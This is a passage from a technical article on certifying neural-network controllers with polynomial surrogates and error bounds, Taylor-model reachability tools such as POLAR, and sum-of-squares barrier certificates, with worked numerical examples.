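On benchmarks with one to seven states, this approach certified every network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons in at most 95 seconds on a desktop processor. The solver dReal, which handles nonlinear functions directly, exceeded a one-hour limit on all but two of these networks. For one of those two, which controls a water tank with a single state, dReal took 459 seconds and this approach took 0.56 seconds.

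These times depend on the known function being easy to linearise. In a harder test on a system with three states, Mathiesen and colleagues compared a 67,000-parameter network with the 4.2-million-parameter network it was meant to imitate. With a tolerance of 0.6, the run examined 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours. A cubic surrogate is much closer to the easy case, although a wide domain or a steep network would still require many splits.

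The linear bounds for the 89-hour test came from CROWN, a bound-propagation method. Bound propagation places each activation function between two straight lines that are valid over its input range. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first gives two linear functions of the state that enclose the network on the whole box. Subtracting linear bounds on p from these leaves a linear function, whose maximum over a box is at a corner, so computing the bound requires no search. The result is less exact than Marabou's but much faster to compute, and the method also covers smooth activations.

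The single neuron shows why linear bounds help. With k(x) = −tanh(x) and p(x) = −x/2, the largest error on [−2, 2] is 0.2664. On the cell [0.8, 1], tanh(x) ranges up to 0.762 and x/2 down to 0.4, so subtracting the two intervals gives a bound of 0.362. Replacing tanh by its tangent at 0.9, which lies above the curve there, accounts for both functions rising together and lowers the bound to 0.268. The bound over all twenty cells of this width that cover the domain is also 0.268. The grid method with 20 points gives 0.316 if it uses the exact Lipschitz constant of k − p, which is ½, and 0.416 if it adds the constants of the two functions. It needs about 700 points to match the linear bounds, because halving the cell width only halves its allowance for error between points, while the excess of a linear bound on a smooth function falls to a quarter. A Taylor model extends linear bounds by propagating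 a polynomial of higher degree and an interval remainder through the network.

### Random samples and what the probability refers to

The computation needed for the methods above can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds avoid this growth, but they don't guarantee the error at every state. *Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Reinforcement Learning and PAC Approximation* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural controller, uses PAC techniques to build a polynomial surrogate with a probabilistic error bound, and then searches for a barrier certificate for the system under the polynomial. The barrier proof therefore covers the polynomial controller, and the probabilistic bound only describes how closely the polynomial approximates the network.

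A later manuscript, *Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees for Stochastic Systems* (2026), spells out such a construction. Draw N states independently at random from the domain. Then run the linear program for minimax fitting on them, which finds the coefficients of p with the smallest number e such that |k(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ)| ≤ e at all N states. The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a theory about problems with infinitely many constraints of which one enforces only a random selection. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) uses the same result for image classifiers and similar networks. It requires

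N ≥ (2/α) · (ln(1/β) + m),

where m is the number of unknowns, here the coefficients of p plus one for e.

Once the program has returned p and e, the bound can still fail at some states, where |k(x) − p(x)| > e. These states have total probability at most α under the distribution that produced the samples, unless the random draw was unlucky, which happens with probability at most β. A small α does not imply a small e.

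For a cubic in six states, m is 85. With α = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, about 19,800 samples suffice, whereas the rigorous check needs 2 × 10¹⁴ grid points. The sample count still depends on the number of states through m. If p is already fixed, only e is unknown, and 1,375 fresh random samples give the same guarantee in any dimension. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies scenario optimisation to neural certificates, also with a sample count that doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space. It describes the approach as suited to high-dimensional systems, but with a small chance of violation.

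The states that violate the bound can be anywhere, and nothing limits the error there. With uniform sampling in six dimensions, 1% of the volume equals that of a cube with sides 46% as long as the domain's. The share is also measured under the sampling distribution, not over the states that the closed loop visits, so a system could come to rest inside the violating set and stay there. The Lie condition has to hold on the zero level set of a barrier certificate, which has zero volume and so could lie entirely within the violating set however small α is. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that such a constraint holds for most cases and not over the entire state space, which can be undesirable in safety-critical applications.

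*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) compares ways of computing the states from which a controller can meet its specification, using a model of a power system. With α and β both set to 0.01, a PAC method accepted 1,079 states that a model-based calculation did not. Not all of these are necessarily errors, since model-based calculations can be cautious. The paper's own method adds a margin to its sampled constraints so that they hold everywhere, and it accepted only states that the model-based calculation also accepted. It needed more samples and produced a more conservative controller.

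The same kind of margin can turn a PAC bound into one for every state, but little is gained. If the set of states that violate the bound has area at most α, it cannot contain a disc of larger area. Every state is therefore close to one where the bound holds, and a Lipschitz constant M limits how much the error can change over that distance. On the unit square with M = 10 and an allowance of 0.05 for this change, the distance must be at most 0.005. Near a corner, only a quarter of the disc lies inside the square, so α must be below 0.00002. For a cubic and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes about 2.5 million samples, more than a hundred times the 20,000 points of the regular grid, and the result still has a probability β of being wrong.

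### Choosing between them

| Method | States covered | Cost | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein formula | All, given a valid L | Negligible to evaluate, but needs a very high degree | Poor |
| Grid and Lipschitz constant | All, given a valid M | About 20,000 points for two states and 2 × 10¹⁴ for six in the example | Improves in proportion to the cell width |
| Mixed-integer programming, bound propagation and splitting | All, apart from rounding errors in the solver | From under a second to days, exponential in the worst case | Close to the true error if the search runs long enough |
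| Random samples (PAC) | All but a share α, with confidence 1 − β | About 20,000 samples for a cubic in six states | Close to the best fit on the samples, with no limit on the error elsewhere |

For two or three states and a moderate Lipschitz constant, the grid is the simplest rigorous choice. Beyond that, splitting with linear bounds is better, and the 2025 results make it practical for some systems with seven states. Random samples are still useful for choosing p, which can then be held fixed during a rigorous check.

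The check takes less computation if it doesn't have to find the smallest μ. In the paper on Bayesian networks, Zeng and colleagues first compute a tolerance radius γ, the largest error around p for which their solver still finds a barrier certificate. They then use interval analysis and Lipschitz estimates to test whether the network stays inside p(x) ± γ. This test can use larger cells where the error is small. With γ = 0.1 and M = 10, a cell whose centre has an error of 0.01 can have a half-diagonal of 0.009, but a cell with an error of 0.09 at its centre can only have one of 0.001. In six dimensions, the larger cell replaces about 530,000 of the smaller ones.

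## How does a Taylor model carry the error through the network?

Taylor models give the surrogate p and its error bound in a single computation that goes through the network one layer at a time.

A Taylor model of order d for a function g on a box is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial of degree at most d and I is an interval, called the remainder, such that g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that p can be any polynomial approximation, not only a Taylor expansion. If I = [a, b], adding (a + b)/2 to p centres the remainder at zero and gives the error bound μ = (b − a)/2.

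### The arithmetic

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard rules. Suppose (p, I) encloses f and (q, J) encloses g on the same box, and let range(r) be an interval that contains every value of the polynomial r on that box.

- **Sum:** (p + q, I + J) encloses f + g.
- **Scaling:** (cp, cI) encloses cf for any constant c, so the remainder grows or shrinks by the factor |c|.
- **Product:** multiplying p + I by q + J gives pq and three interval terms. Let r be the part of pq with degree above d. Then fg has the model (pq − r, range(r) + range(p)·J + range(q)·I + I·J).

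The product rule removes the high-degree terms from the polynomial and adds their range to the remainder. This keeps the degree at most d no matter how many products follow, which suits a sum-of-squares proof.

Composition turns a Taylor model p + I of f into an enclosure of σ(f(x)), where σ is an activation function. It first computes an interval that contains all values of p + I, then finds a polynomial s and a remainder S such that s + S encloses σ on that interval. Finally, it substitutes p + I into s, using the rules for sums and products, and adds S.

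For the first layer, the input model of each state variable is the variable itself with a remainder of zero. In each layer, multiplying by the weights and adding constants needs only sums and scaling, so it causes no truncation. Applying the activation function then needs one composition for each neuron. The output models of each layer are the input models of the next.

### One neuron, then two layers

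For k(x) = −3 tanh(x) on [−0.5, 0.5], the Taylor expansion of tanh at 0 gives the approximation x − x³/3. The error tanh(x) − x + x³/3 has derivative x² − tanh²(x), which is never negative, so the error is largest in magnitude at the ends of the interval, where it is ±0.0038. Multiplying by the output weight −3 gives the polynomial −3x + x³ with a remainder of about ±0.0114.

A program needs a method that works for more than one function, so POLAR uses the Lagrange form of the remainder, which bounds the error using the next derivative. The x⁴ coefficient of tanh is zero, so the cubic is also the order-4 expansion, and the bound uses the fifth derivative. That derivative is at most 16 in absolute value on this interval, which gives a remainder of ±0.0125 for k. Halving the interval to [−0.25, 0.25] reduces the true remainder to 0.0004.

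Unlike an output range, the polynomial also records how the output depends on the state. Suppose the system is dx/dt = u and the controller holds its output for 0.1 seconds, so that the next state is x + 0.1·k(x). Adding the intervals for x and 0.1·k(x) gives ±0.639, which suggests that the state may move outwards. The Taylor model gives 0.7x + 0.1x³ with a remainder of ±0.0011, which stays within ±0.364, close to the true limit of 0.361.

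Squaring the model of k at order 3 gives the polynomial 9x² and the remainder [−0.391, 0.031]. Truncation moves the terms −6x⁴ + x⁶ into the remainder, where they account for 0.359 of its width of 0.422. At order 6, these terms would stay in the polynomial, and the remainder would be about ±0.031.

Now let a second neuron take k(x) with weight 0.2, so that the network computes tanh(0.2·k(x)). Scaling gives −0.6x + 0.2x³ with a remainder of ±0.00227, a fifth of the earlier one. The input v of the second neuron lies within ±0.277, where v − v³/3 differs from tanh(v) by at most 0.00021. Substituting the model for v gives

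−0.6x + 0.272x³, with a remainder of about ±0.0047.

The first layer contributes 0.00227 of this remainder, cubing v adds 0.00226 (mostly truncated terms) and the second activation function adds 0.00021. The true error of the cubic is 0.0044.

A large weight multiplies the incoming remainder and widens the interval on which the next activation function needs an enclosure. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, the remainder from the first layer would be five times as large, and the second neuron's input would range over ±1.386. On that interval the same cubic differs from tanh by up to 0.384, about 1,800 times as much as before. A later output weight multiplies the remainder again, so a weight of 10 would turn ±0.0047 into ±0.047.

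In a wider layer, each neuron adds up the remainders of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With 64 inputs, each with a remainder of ±0.001 and a weight with absolute value 0.5, the sum is ±0.032 before the activation function adds its own error.

### Whole network or neuron by neuron

ReachNN (Huang et al., 2019) fits a Bernstein polynomial to the whole network at once, so errors cannot build up from layer to layer. However, its sampling grid becomes too large when the system has more than a few state variables.

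POLAR applies Bernstein polynomials to single neurons instead. An activation function has one input, so a few points on an interval are enough, however many states the system has. With 100 points per neuron, a network with three layers of 64 neurons needs 19,200 evaluations of a scalar function. POLAR bounds the error with the same grid method, adding an allowance of L(b − a)/m for m sample points on an interval [a, b], where L is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function.

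For tanh on [−0.5, 0.5], the allowance with 100 points is still 0.01, more than twice the Lagrange remainder bound of 0.0042. Taylor expansion is therefore usually better for a smooth activation function on a short interval. POLAR computes both enclosures and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after composition.

It matters to compare the polynomials after composition because the one with the smaller error can give the larger remainder. The POLAR paper by Huang and colleagues gives an example with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid function. The Taylor cubic has the smaller error, but its linear coefficient is 0.25 against 0.24855 for the other, so it passes on slightly more of the incoming remainder. For an input remainder of ±0.1, the paper reports a final remainder of about ±0.047 for the Taylor cubic and ±0.025 for the other. The rules above give only about ±0.026 for the Taylor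 cubic, since 0.25 · 0.1 is 0.025 and the cubic term adds very little. Its remainder is still the larger of the two, but by much less than in the published figures.

ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, and for this function the papers replace sampling with an exact argument. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial p never lies below it. On an interval [a, b] with a < 0 < b, the gap between the two is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). Lowering the polynomial by half of that gap gives the Taylor model

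(p(x) − p(0)/2, [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2]).

On [−1, 1] at order 2, p(x) = (x + 1)²/4 and p(0) = ¼, so the remainder is ±⅛. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the model is x or 0 with no remainder. Wang and colleagues report that, on one benchmark with a ReLU network, this enclosure took 1.8 seconds, against 7.1 seconds for the original POLAR, and gave tighter results.

### Why the remainders grow, and how to slow them

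Multiplying a box by a matrix usually gives a shape that is not a box, so interval arithmetic encloses the result in a larger box and loses information. This is called the wrapping effect. For example, a 45° rotation turns the square [−r, r]² into a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond has sides √2 times as long. After eight such steps the enclosing square is 16 times as wide as the original, even though eight 45° rotations make a full turn and leave the square unchanged. The wrapping effect occurs in Taylor models because their remainders are boxes and every layer multiplies them by a weight matrix.

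POLAR avoids much of the loss by postponing the interval evaluation. In each layer, it separates the linear terms of the activation polynomials, with coefficient matrix Q, from the rest. The linear terms multiply an incoming remainder by QW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. POLAR stores this matrix together with the original box, multiplies it by the matrices of later layers, and computes an interval only at the end. In the rotation example, this would give the original square. The nonlinear terms still need an interval evaluation in every layer. The running time grows quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly.

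Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a quadrotor model with 12 states and a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They followed an initial set of radius 0.1 for 50 control steps with models of order 3. The remainder of one state variable had a final width of 0.0018 with plain Taylor models, 0.0017 with the Bernstein option added, and 0.00022 with symbolic remainders. Symbolic remainders therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction in width in that test. For a radius of 0.4, however, only order 4 models with both techniques completed all 50 steps, and they used Bernstein polynomials for 3.25% of the neuron enclosures.

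In the same test, with both techniques at order 4, increasing the radius of the initial set eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.4, increased the final width about 600-fold, from 0.000062 to 0.037. The time rose from 270 to 1,271 seconds.

### What the reachability tools achieved

ReachNN, POLAR and POLAR-Express all enclose the states that a system can reach within a fixed number of control steps. Between steps, they also use Taylor models to enclose the solutions of the differential equation.

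In the 2019 experiments, Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with a method that passes only output intervals from the network to the differential equation. On a system with two states, the interval enclosures became too large after 25 steps, while the polynomial ones stayed tight for all 35, which proved that the system reaches its goal. They also compared ReachNN with Verisig, a tool that rewrites sigmoid and tanh networks as hybrid systems. Each tool proved that the system reaches its goal for six of twelve such controllers. On the four that both verified, ReachNN took 35 to 57 times as long.

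In its 2021 paper, POLAR verified all 28 test cases and, according to Huang and colleagues, ran 8 times as fast on average as the next most efficient tool. On a benchmark with four states, it needed 19 to 32 seconds, while a GPU-accelerated version of ReachNN needed 1,130 to 13,350 seconds. On the quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 spent more than five hours on three control steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth.

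The table gives times in seconds for three of the larger systems. CORA, another reachability tool, represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which generalise boxes and can have curved sides.

| System | POLAR (2021) | Verisig 2.0 (2021) | POLAR-Express, one thread (2023) | Verisig 2.0 (2023) | CORA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, 6 states | 312 | 5,045 | 4.5 | 1,980 | 3.7 |
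| Attitude control, 6 states | 194 | Not verified | 10.6 | Not verified | 1.9 |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | 1,271 | Not verified | 1,007 | Not verified | Invalid enclosure |

The cruise controller's drop from 312 to 4.5 seconds presumably comes from different settings. It is a tanh network, and Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is exactly the same as POLAR for networks without ReLU. Both papers also describe the same type of processor. With 12 threads, the quadrotor took 529 seconds.

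POLAR-Express verified more of the benchmarks than any of the six tools compared with it, but CORA was faster on attitude control and a spacecraft docking problem. On the quadrotor, however, CORA's enclosures failed to contain simulated trajectories, so they could not support a proof. Wang and colleagues attribute POLAR-Express's results to enclosing the network as a function and not only its output range. The evidence for this is mixed, because a baseline that combined the network verifier α,β-CROWN with a flow solver proved the required property on none of the benchmarks, but CORA, which they also class as a range method, proved it on most.

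Later tools have mixed the two approaches. Four tools took part in the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP 2026, a yearly friendly competition for verification software, and POLAR was not among them. One of the four, CROWN-Reach, bounds the network above and below with linear functions and encloses the physical system with Taylor models (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). It combines the two symbolically, which preserves the dependence on the state, and splits the initial set where the result is too loose. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the physical system but uses zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach may avoid higher-order polynomials inside the network because linear enclosures on many small boxes run well on GPUs.

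### From a time limit to a barrier certificate

An enclosure computed for 50 control steps covers only those steps, unless the enclosure at some step lies inside the initial set. In that case the argument repeats and covers all later times, but this does not happen when the controller drives the system to a distant target. A barrier certificate can cover all times without such a return, and the same network enclosures can supply the polynomial and error bound that its proof needs.

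The procedure covers the domain D with cells, usually boxes. On each cell Cᵢ, it pushes the state variables through the network and obtains a polynomial pᵢ and an error bound μᵢ with |k(x) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ μᵢ for every x in Cᵢ. Then it searches for a single function B that meets the usual conditions on the initial and unsafe sets and satisfies, for every cell,

∇B(x) · f(x, pᵢ(x) + ε) > 0 for all x in Cᵢ with B(x) = 0 and all ε in [−μᵢ, μᵢ].

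Every state of D with B = 0 lies in at least one cell, so the argument for a single polynomial applies there unchanged.

The network enclosures are easier to obtain here than in reachability analysis because each starts from a box with zero remainder, so errors build up over the layers of the network but not over time.

An example is the controller k(x) = −3 tanh(x) with dx/dt = u, D = [−2, 2] and B = 1 − x². A single cubic Taylor expansion at 0 has an error of 4.89 at the ends of D. At x = 1, the polynomial equals −2, so the guaranteed lower bound on the Lie derivative is 2 · (2 − 4.89), which is negative, and the proof fails. Splitting D at ±0.5 and ±1.5 gives five cells. On the cell [0.5, 1.5], a cubic expanded at x = 1 has an error of at most 0.0103, so the Lie derivative at x = 1 is at least 4.55, compared with a true value of 4.57. The cell around −1 gives the same bound by symmetry.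 The other three cells contain no state with B = 0, so their conditions hold automatically.

Only the cells that the zero level set of B crosses matter, but they are not known in advance. The search can start with coarse cells, find a candidate B, and refine the cells where B is near zero. Once B is fixed, the conditions on different cells share no unknowns, so a computer can check them in parallel as separate small problems.

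The order of the Taylor models also affects the size of the solver's problem. If B has degree 4, the models have order 3 and one control input enters the dynamics as before, each Lie condition is a polynomial of degree 6 in the states and ε. For two states and 100 cells, this gives 100 Gram matrices of side 20, a modest problem. For seven states, cutting each axis only once gives 128 cells, each with a Gram matrix of side 165 and 3,003 equations, or about 384,000 equations in all. A solver would have to exploit the fact that the cells share only the 330 coefficients of B.

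Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, come closest to this procedure. They divide the safe set into regions, compute linear lower and upper bounds on a network in each, and search for one SOS barrier function that satisfies a condition in every region. They replace the network's output with a free variable that lies between the two linear functions, and this variable plays the role of ε. Their optimization problem is convex, and they report results for networks with hundreds of neurons per layer.

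Their network, by contrast, gives the next state of a discrete-time system, with the controller already built in, and Gaussian noise disturbs every step. The barrier condition limits the average rise of B to β per step, which gives a lower bound of 1 − (η + βN) on the probability of staying safe for N steps, where η bounds B on the initial set. The sign of B is reversed from the convention used here. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, the bound is 0.89 after 1,000 steps and falls to zero after 9,900. The time limit is partly inherent in the problem, since unbounded noise eventually drives any system out of a bounded safe set.

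No published work appears to carry out the full procedure, with higher-order Taylor models on the cells and one polynomial barrier certificate for a continuous closed loop, although all the components exist. Among the methods already described, that of Zeng and colleagues uses one polynomial for the whole domain, and those of Mathiesen and colleagues and Vertovec and colleagues do not search for a polynomial barrier certificate. The reachability papers use sampled controllers, but their enclosures can be reused for a continuous one because a Taylor model of k describes only the network, not when the controller updates. A proof for a controller that updates only at intervals would still need a barrier condition that accounts for the time between updates.

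## How does the error enter the barrier conditions?

Given the polynomial p and the bound μ, the proof works with the system

dx/dt = f(x, p(x) + ε), with ε in [−μ, μ],

and looks for one function B that is valid for every value of the error variable ε. Only the Lie condition changes. It becomes

∇B(x) · f(x, p(x) + ε) > 0 for every x in D with B(x) = 0 and every ε in [−μ, μ].

### From the polynomial back to the network

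At any state x in D with B(x) = 0, the actual error ε* = k(x) − p(x) lies in [−μ, μ], so the condition above holds for ε = ε*. With this value, it is the Lie condition for the network k, so B is a barrier certificate for the closed loop with k.

This argument relies only on the network being continuous and staying within μ of p on D. The same B therefore works for every continuous controller within that bound, as Zeng and colleagues state in a proposition. After retraining a network, an engineer only has to check the error bound again.

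The error changes as the system moves, because ε* depends on the state. The Lie condition allows for this because it applies to each state separately, with a possibly different ε at each, but B must be the same for all ε. An example is a mass on a spring, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u, with p = 0 and μ = 0.1. If ε is constant, the trajectory is a circle around the point (ε, 0), and a trajectory that starts within 0.5 of the origin never gets farther away than 0.7. But the single neuron k(x) = 0.1 tanh(50x₂) also satisfies the error bound, and it always pushes in the direction of motion. The amplitude of the oscillation then grows by almost 0.2 every half turn and eventually passes any limit. Proving safety separately for each constant ε would therefore not cover this controller.

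The idea of an error variable predates its use for neural controllers. *Domain-of-Attraction Estimation for Uncertain Non-polynomial Systems* (2013) used polynomial interpolation and error analysis to compute an uncertain polynomial system whose trajectories include all those of the original system. *Chebyshev Approximation and Higher Order Derivatives of Lyapunov Functions* (Han and Panagou, 2017) treated the problem with and without the approximation remainder. Without the remainder, the result describes only the approximating system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined a polynomial inclusion of the network with sum-of-squares relaxation for systems with up to 12 states.

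### The sum-of-squares constraint

The interval [−μ, μ] is the set of ε with μ² − ε² ≥ 0, so a single polynomial inequality describes it. The variable ε joins the state variables, and the Lie condition holds if

∇B · f(x, p(x) + ε) − λB − Σ φₗhₗ − ν(μ² − ε²) − δ₂

is a sum of squares in x and ε together. The polynomials λ and φₗ and the constant δ₂ have the same roles as in the constraint without an error variable. The new term, ν(μ² − ε²), restricts the condition to the allowed errors. Its multiplier ν must be SOS, and it may depend on both x and ε. Han and Panagou state the general rule behind these choices, which gives free polynomials such as λ to equations and SOS multipliers to inequalities.

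At a state in D where B = 0, and for an error with |ε| ≤ μ, the term λB is zero and the other two subtracted products are non-negative, so the Lie derivative is at least δ₂.

Zeng and colleagues let only ν depend on ε. Letting λ and φₗ depend on ε too is equally sound and may help find a certificate, but it adds unknowns. If the size of the interval is also unknown, as when they search for the largest tolerance radius γ, the product of ν and γ² adds another bilinear term.

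### Checking only the ends of the interval

In many physical models the input enters linearly, so that f(x, u) = f₀(x) + g(x)u. Motor torques and forces usually act in this way. The Lie derivative is then a(x) + b(x)ε, where

a = ∇B · (f₀ + gp) and b = ∇B · g.

The function a is the nominal Lie derivative, the value for ε = 0. For a fixed state, a + bε is a straight line in ε, so its smallest value over the interval occurs at one of the ends. It is enough to check ε = μ and ε = −μ, which together are equivalent to

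a(x) > μ|b(x)| for every x in D with B(x) = 0.

Eliminating the error variable leaves two polynomial conditions in x alone, a + μb > 0 and a − μb > 0. Each may have its own multiplier λ.

The multiplier ν gives the same inequality at each state. Suppose ν depends only on x. Then a + bε − ν(μ² − ε²) is a quadratic in ε, and for ν > 0 it is non-negative for all ε exactly when a ≥ νμ² + b²/(4ν). The right-hand side is smallest at ν = |b|/(2μ), where it equals μ|b|. However, |b| has a corner wherever b changes sign, so a polynomial ν usually cannot equal |b|/(2μ) everywhere. Checking the condition at the endpoints ε = ±μ avoids the small loss this causes.

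The inequality also shows that the error matters only in the direction the input acts. A motor, for example, changes a vehicle's speed directly but its position only through the speed. At boundary states where the gradient of B points along the position axis, b is therefore zero and the approximation error does not affect the barrier condition.

Treating the error as a disturbance of the state loses information about the direction in which it acts. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also starts with the error as a bounded disturbance of the input, but then uses Lipschitz continuity of the dynamics to convert it into a bounded disturbance of the state. Its network replaces a model predictive controller, which computes its input by repeated optimisation, and training has to meet an error bound fixed in advance. The state disturbance suits that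 kind of control design. In a barrier proof, a disturbance of size μ‖g‖ in any direction would require a > μ‖g‖‖∇B‖, which is at least as hard to satisfy as a > μ|∇B · g|.

Checking only the ends of the error interval, ε = −μ and ε = μ, is not enough if the input enters non-linearly. The thrust of a propeller, for example, is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. If the Lie derivative contains (p(x) + ε)², with p(x) = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, the square is 0.01 at ε = −0.2 and 0.09 at ε = 0.2, but it is zero at ε = −0.1. Such systems need the version with ν.

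### Several inputs

A controller with m outputs has m polynomials pᵢ, error bounds μᵢ and error variables εᵢ. If gᵢ is the vector that multiplies input i, the condition becomes

a(x) > Σ μᵢ |∇B(x) · gᵢ(x)| for every x in D with B(x) = 0.

If every output has the same error bound μ, the nominal Lie derivative must exceed μ times the sum of the |∇B · gᵢ|. There are three ways to write this condition for a solver.

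One formulation keeps the error variables in a single constraint with n + m variables and m multipliers νᵢ. Another checks every corner of the box of errors, which gives 2ᵐ constraints in x alone: 2 for one input, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. A third introduces m new polynomials sᵢ and requires sᵢ ≥ ∇B · gᵢ, sᵢ ≥ −∇B · gᵢ and a > Σ μᵢsᵢ. This gives only 2m + 1 constraints, all linear in the unknowns if the multipliers λ are fixed. It is somewhat more conservative, because a polynomial sᵢ cannot exactly follow the kinks in |∇B · gᵢ|.

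The table compares the three for 12 states and four inputs, with B of degree 4, pᵢ of degree 3, sᵢ of degree 4 and constant gᵢ. It counts only the Lie condition and assumes that the solver uses all monomials up to the required degree.

| Formulation | Constraints | Largest Gram matrix side | Equations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variables and multipliers νᵢ | 1 | 969 | 74,613 |
| All corners | 16 | 455 | 297,024 |
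| Polynomials sᵢ | 9 | 455 | 33,124 |

The corner version has the most equations, but its constraints share only the coefficients of B. Once B is fixed, they split into 16 separate problems with 18,564 equations each.

The physical model may add more error variables. If f contains a sine, one can replace it with a polynomial plus a second bounded error δ, and Zeng and colleagues suggest Taylor models for this. The Lie derivative can then contain the product of δ and a control error ε. Checking the corners is still enough, because the Lie derivative changes linearly with each error variable when the others are fixed.

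Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, report how the number of corners affects computation time on two robot models. They split the heading angle into sectors and replaced sine and cosine with straight lines in each. The sine and cosine errors give four corners per sector, so 4 sectors need 16 conditions and 16 sectors need 64. For a turning vehicle with five states, going from 4 to 16 sectors increased the time to convergence from 6.1 to 32.8 minutes and the share of sampled states inside the certified region from 45.3% to 51.1%. For a planar multirotor with six states, the time rose from 35.4 to 170.3 minutes, while the share rose only from 49.4% to 51.9%. Their errors come from approximating the robot's physics rather than a neural network, and they search for a controller together with B,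 but the error variables enter the Lie condition in the same way.

### A complete example

An example is the system dx/dt = x + u on the domain |x| ≤ 1. Without control, the state moves away from zero. The controller is a network with one neuron, k(x) = −3 tanh(x). The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the unsafe set is 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.

The surrogate is the cubic Taylor polynomial p(x) = −3x + x³. Its error is largest at the ends of the domain, where it is 0.2848, so μ = 0.285 is valid. The system with the error variable is

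dx/dt = −2x + x³ + ε, with ε in [−0.285, 0.285].

Let B(x) = r² − x², with r still to be chosen. B is non-negative on the initial set if r ≥ 0.5 and negative on the unsafe set if r < 0.9. The Lie derivative is

−2x(−2x + x³ + ε) = 4x² − 2x⁴ − 2xε.

B is zero at x = r and x = −r. The worst error pushes the state outwards, so it is 0.285 at x = r and −0.285 at x = −r. In both cases the Lie derivative equals 2r(2r − r³ − 0.285), and the condition is

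2r − r³ > 0.285.

The left-hand side is 0.875 at r = 0.5 and 1.071 at r = 0.9, and it peaks at about 1.089 when r = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. Every r with 0.5 ≤ r < 0.9 therefore gives a valid certificate. The margin is large because the controller is much stronger than the unstable term x. With a gain of 1.2 instead of 3, the same calculation fails.

A solver would have to find the multipliers as well. For r² = 2/3 they are simple enough to write down. Take λ = 2x² − 5/3, ν = 1, δ₂ = 1 and no multiplier for the domain. Then λB = 3x² − 2x⁴ − 10/9, and the expression in the SOS constraint becomes

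x² − 2xε + ε² + 10/9 − 0.285² − 1 = (x − ε)² + 0.0299,

which is a sum of squares. For the initial set, B − (¼ − x²) is the constant 5/12. For the unsafe set, −B − 0.1 − (x² − 0.81) is the constant 0.043. These three identities prove that dx/dt = x − 3 tanh(x) never reaches the unsafe set from the initial set. The set where B ≥ 0 lies strictly inside the domain, so no trajectory that starts in the initial set can escape the proof by leaving D.

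At |x| = 0.816, the condition guarantees a Lie derivative of at least 1.31. The nominal value is 1.78 and the network's value is 1.96. The network's value is higher because the network always pushes towards zero more strongly than its surrogate p does, so the outward error that the proof allows for never occurs.

### Bounds that vary with the state

A single number μ has to cover the largest error in the domain, but the Lie condition needs the bound only where B = 0. In the example, the error at the ends of the domain determines μ, while the error at |x| = 0.816 is 0.114. A bound μ(x) that varies with the state is less conservative.

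If μ(x) is a polynomial, it can replace the constant μ in both forms of the condition. The constraint μ² − ε² ≥ 0 becomes μ(x)² − ε² ≥ 0, and the two endpoints become p(x) + μ(x) and p(x) − μ(x). Substituting ε = μ(x)s, with s in [−1, 1], can also keep the extra variable on the same scale however small the error is. The proof still carries over to the network by the same argument, which compares k(x) and p(x) at one state at a time.

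For the cubic surrogate in the example, μ(x) = 0.285x⁴ is valid on the whole domain and lowers the bound at |x| = 0.816 from 0.285 to 0.127. The error interval can also be asymmetric. On this domain, k(x) lies between p(x) and p(x) − 0.4x⁵, because tanh(x) lies between x − x³/3 and x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15. This interval excludes errors that push outwards.

| Assumption about k(x) − p(x) | Guaranteed Lie derivative at \|x\| = 0.816 |
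|---|---|
| Within ±0.285 | 1.31 |
| Within ±0.285x⁴ | 1.57 |
| Between 0 and −0.4x⁵ | 1.78 |

The varying bounds also make it possible to prove smaller sets safe. With the constant bound, the condition 2r − r³ > 0.285 fails for r below about 0.144, so no certificate of this form can show that the state stays within 0.1 of zero. The condition fails there because the bound allows the same error near zero, where the controller's output shrinks. With μ(x) = 0.285x⁴, the condition holds for every r in the domain.

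An error bound that depends on x can raise the degree of the conditions. In the example, the Lie derivative has degree 4 with the constant bound but degree 5 with 0.285x⁴, which becomes 6 in an SOS constraint because SOS polynomials have even degree. The form with ν squares the bound, so μ(x) contributes twice its degree. A bound whose degree is no higher than that of p does not raise the degree of the end conditions.

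A bound that is constant on each cell of a partition avoids the increase in degree but needs more constraints. Chaubey and colleagues use such bounds, with sectors as the cells. With 4 sectors, the error is at most 0.211 everywhere. With 16 sectors, the bound for the cosine is between 0.004 and 0.019, depending on the sector. The error also has a constant sign within each sector, so the scaled error variable can range over an interval such as [0, 1] instead of the symmetric [−1, 1].

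## How is the optimisation problem solved, and on which systems has it worked?

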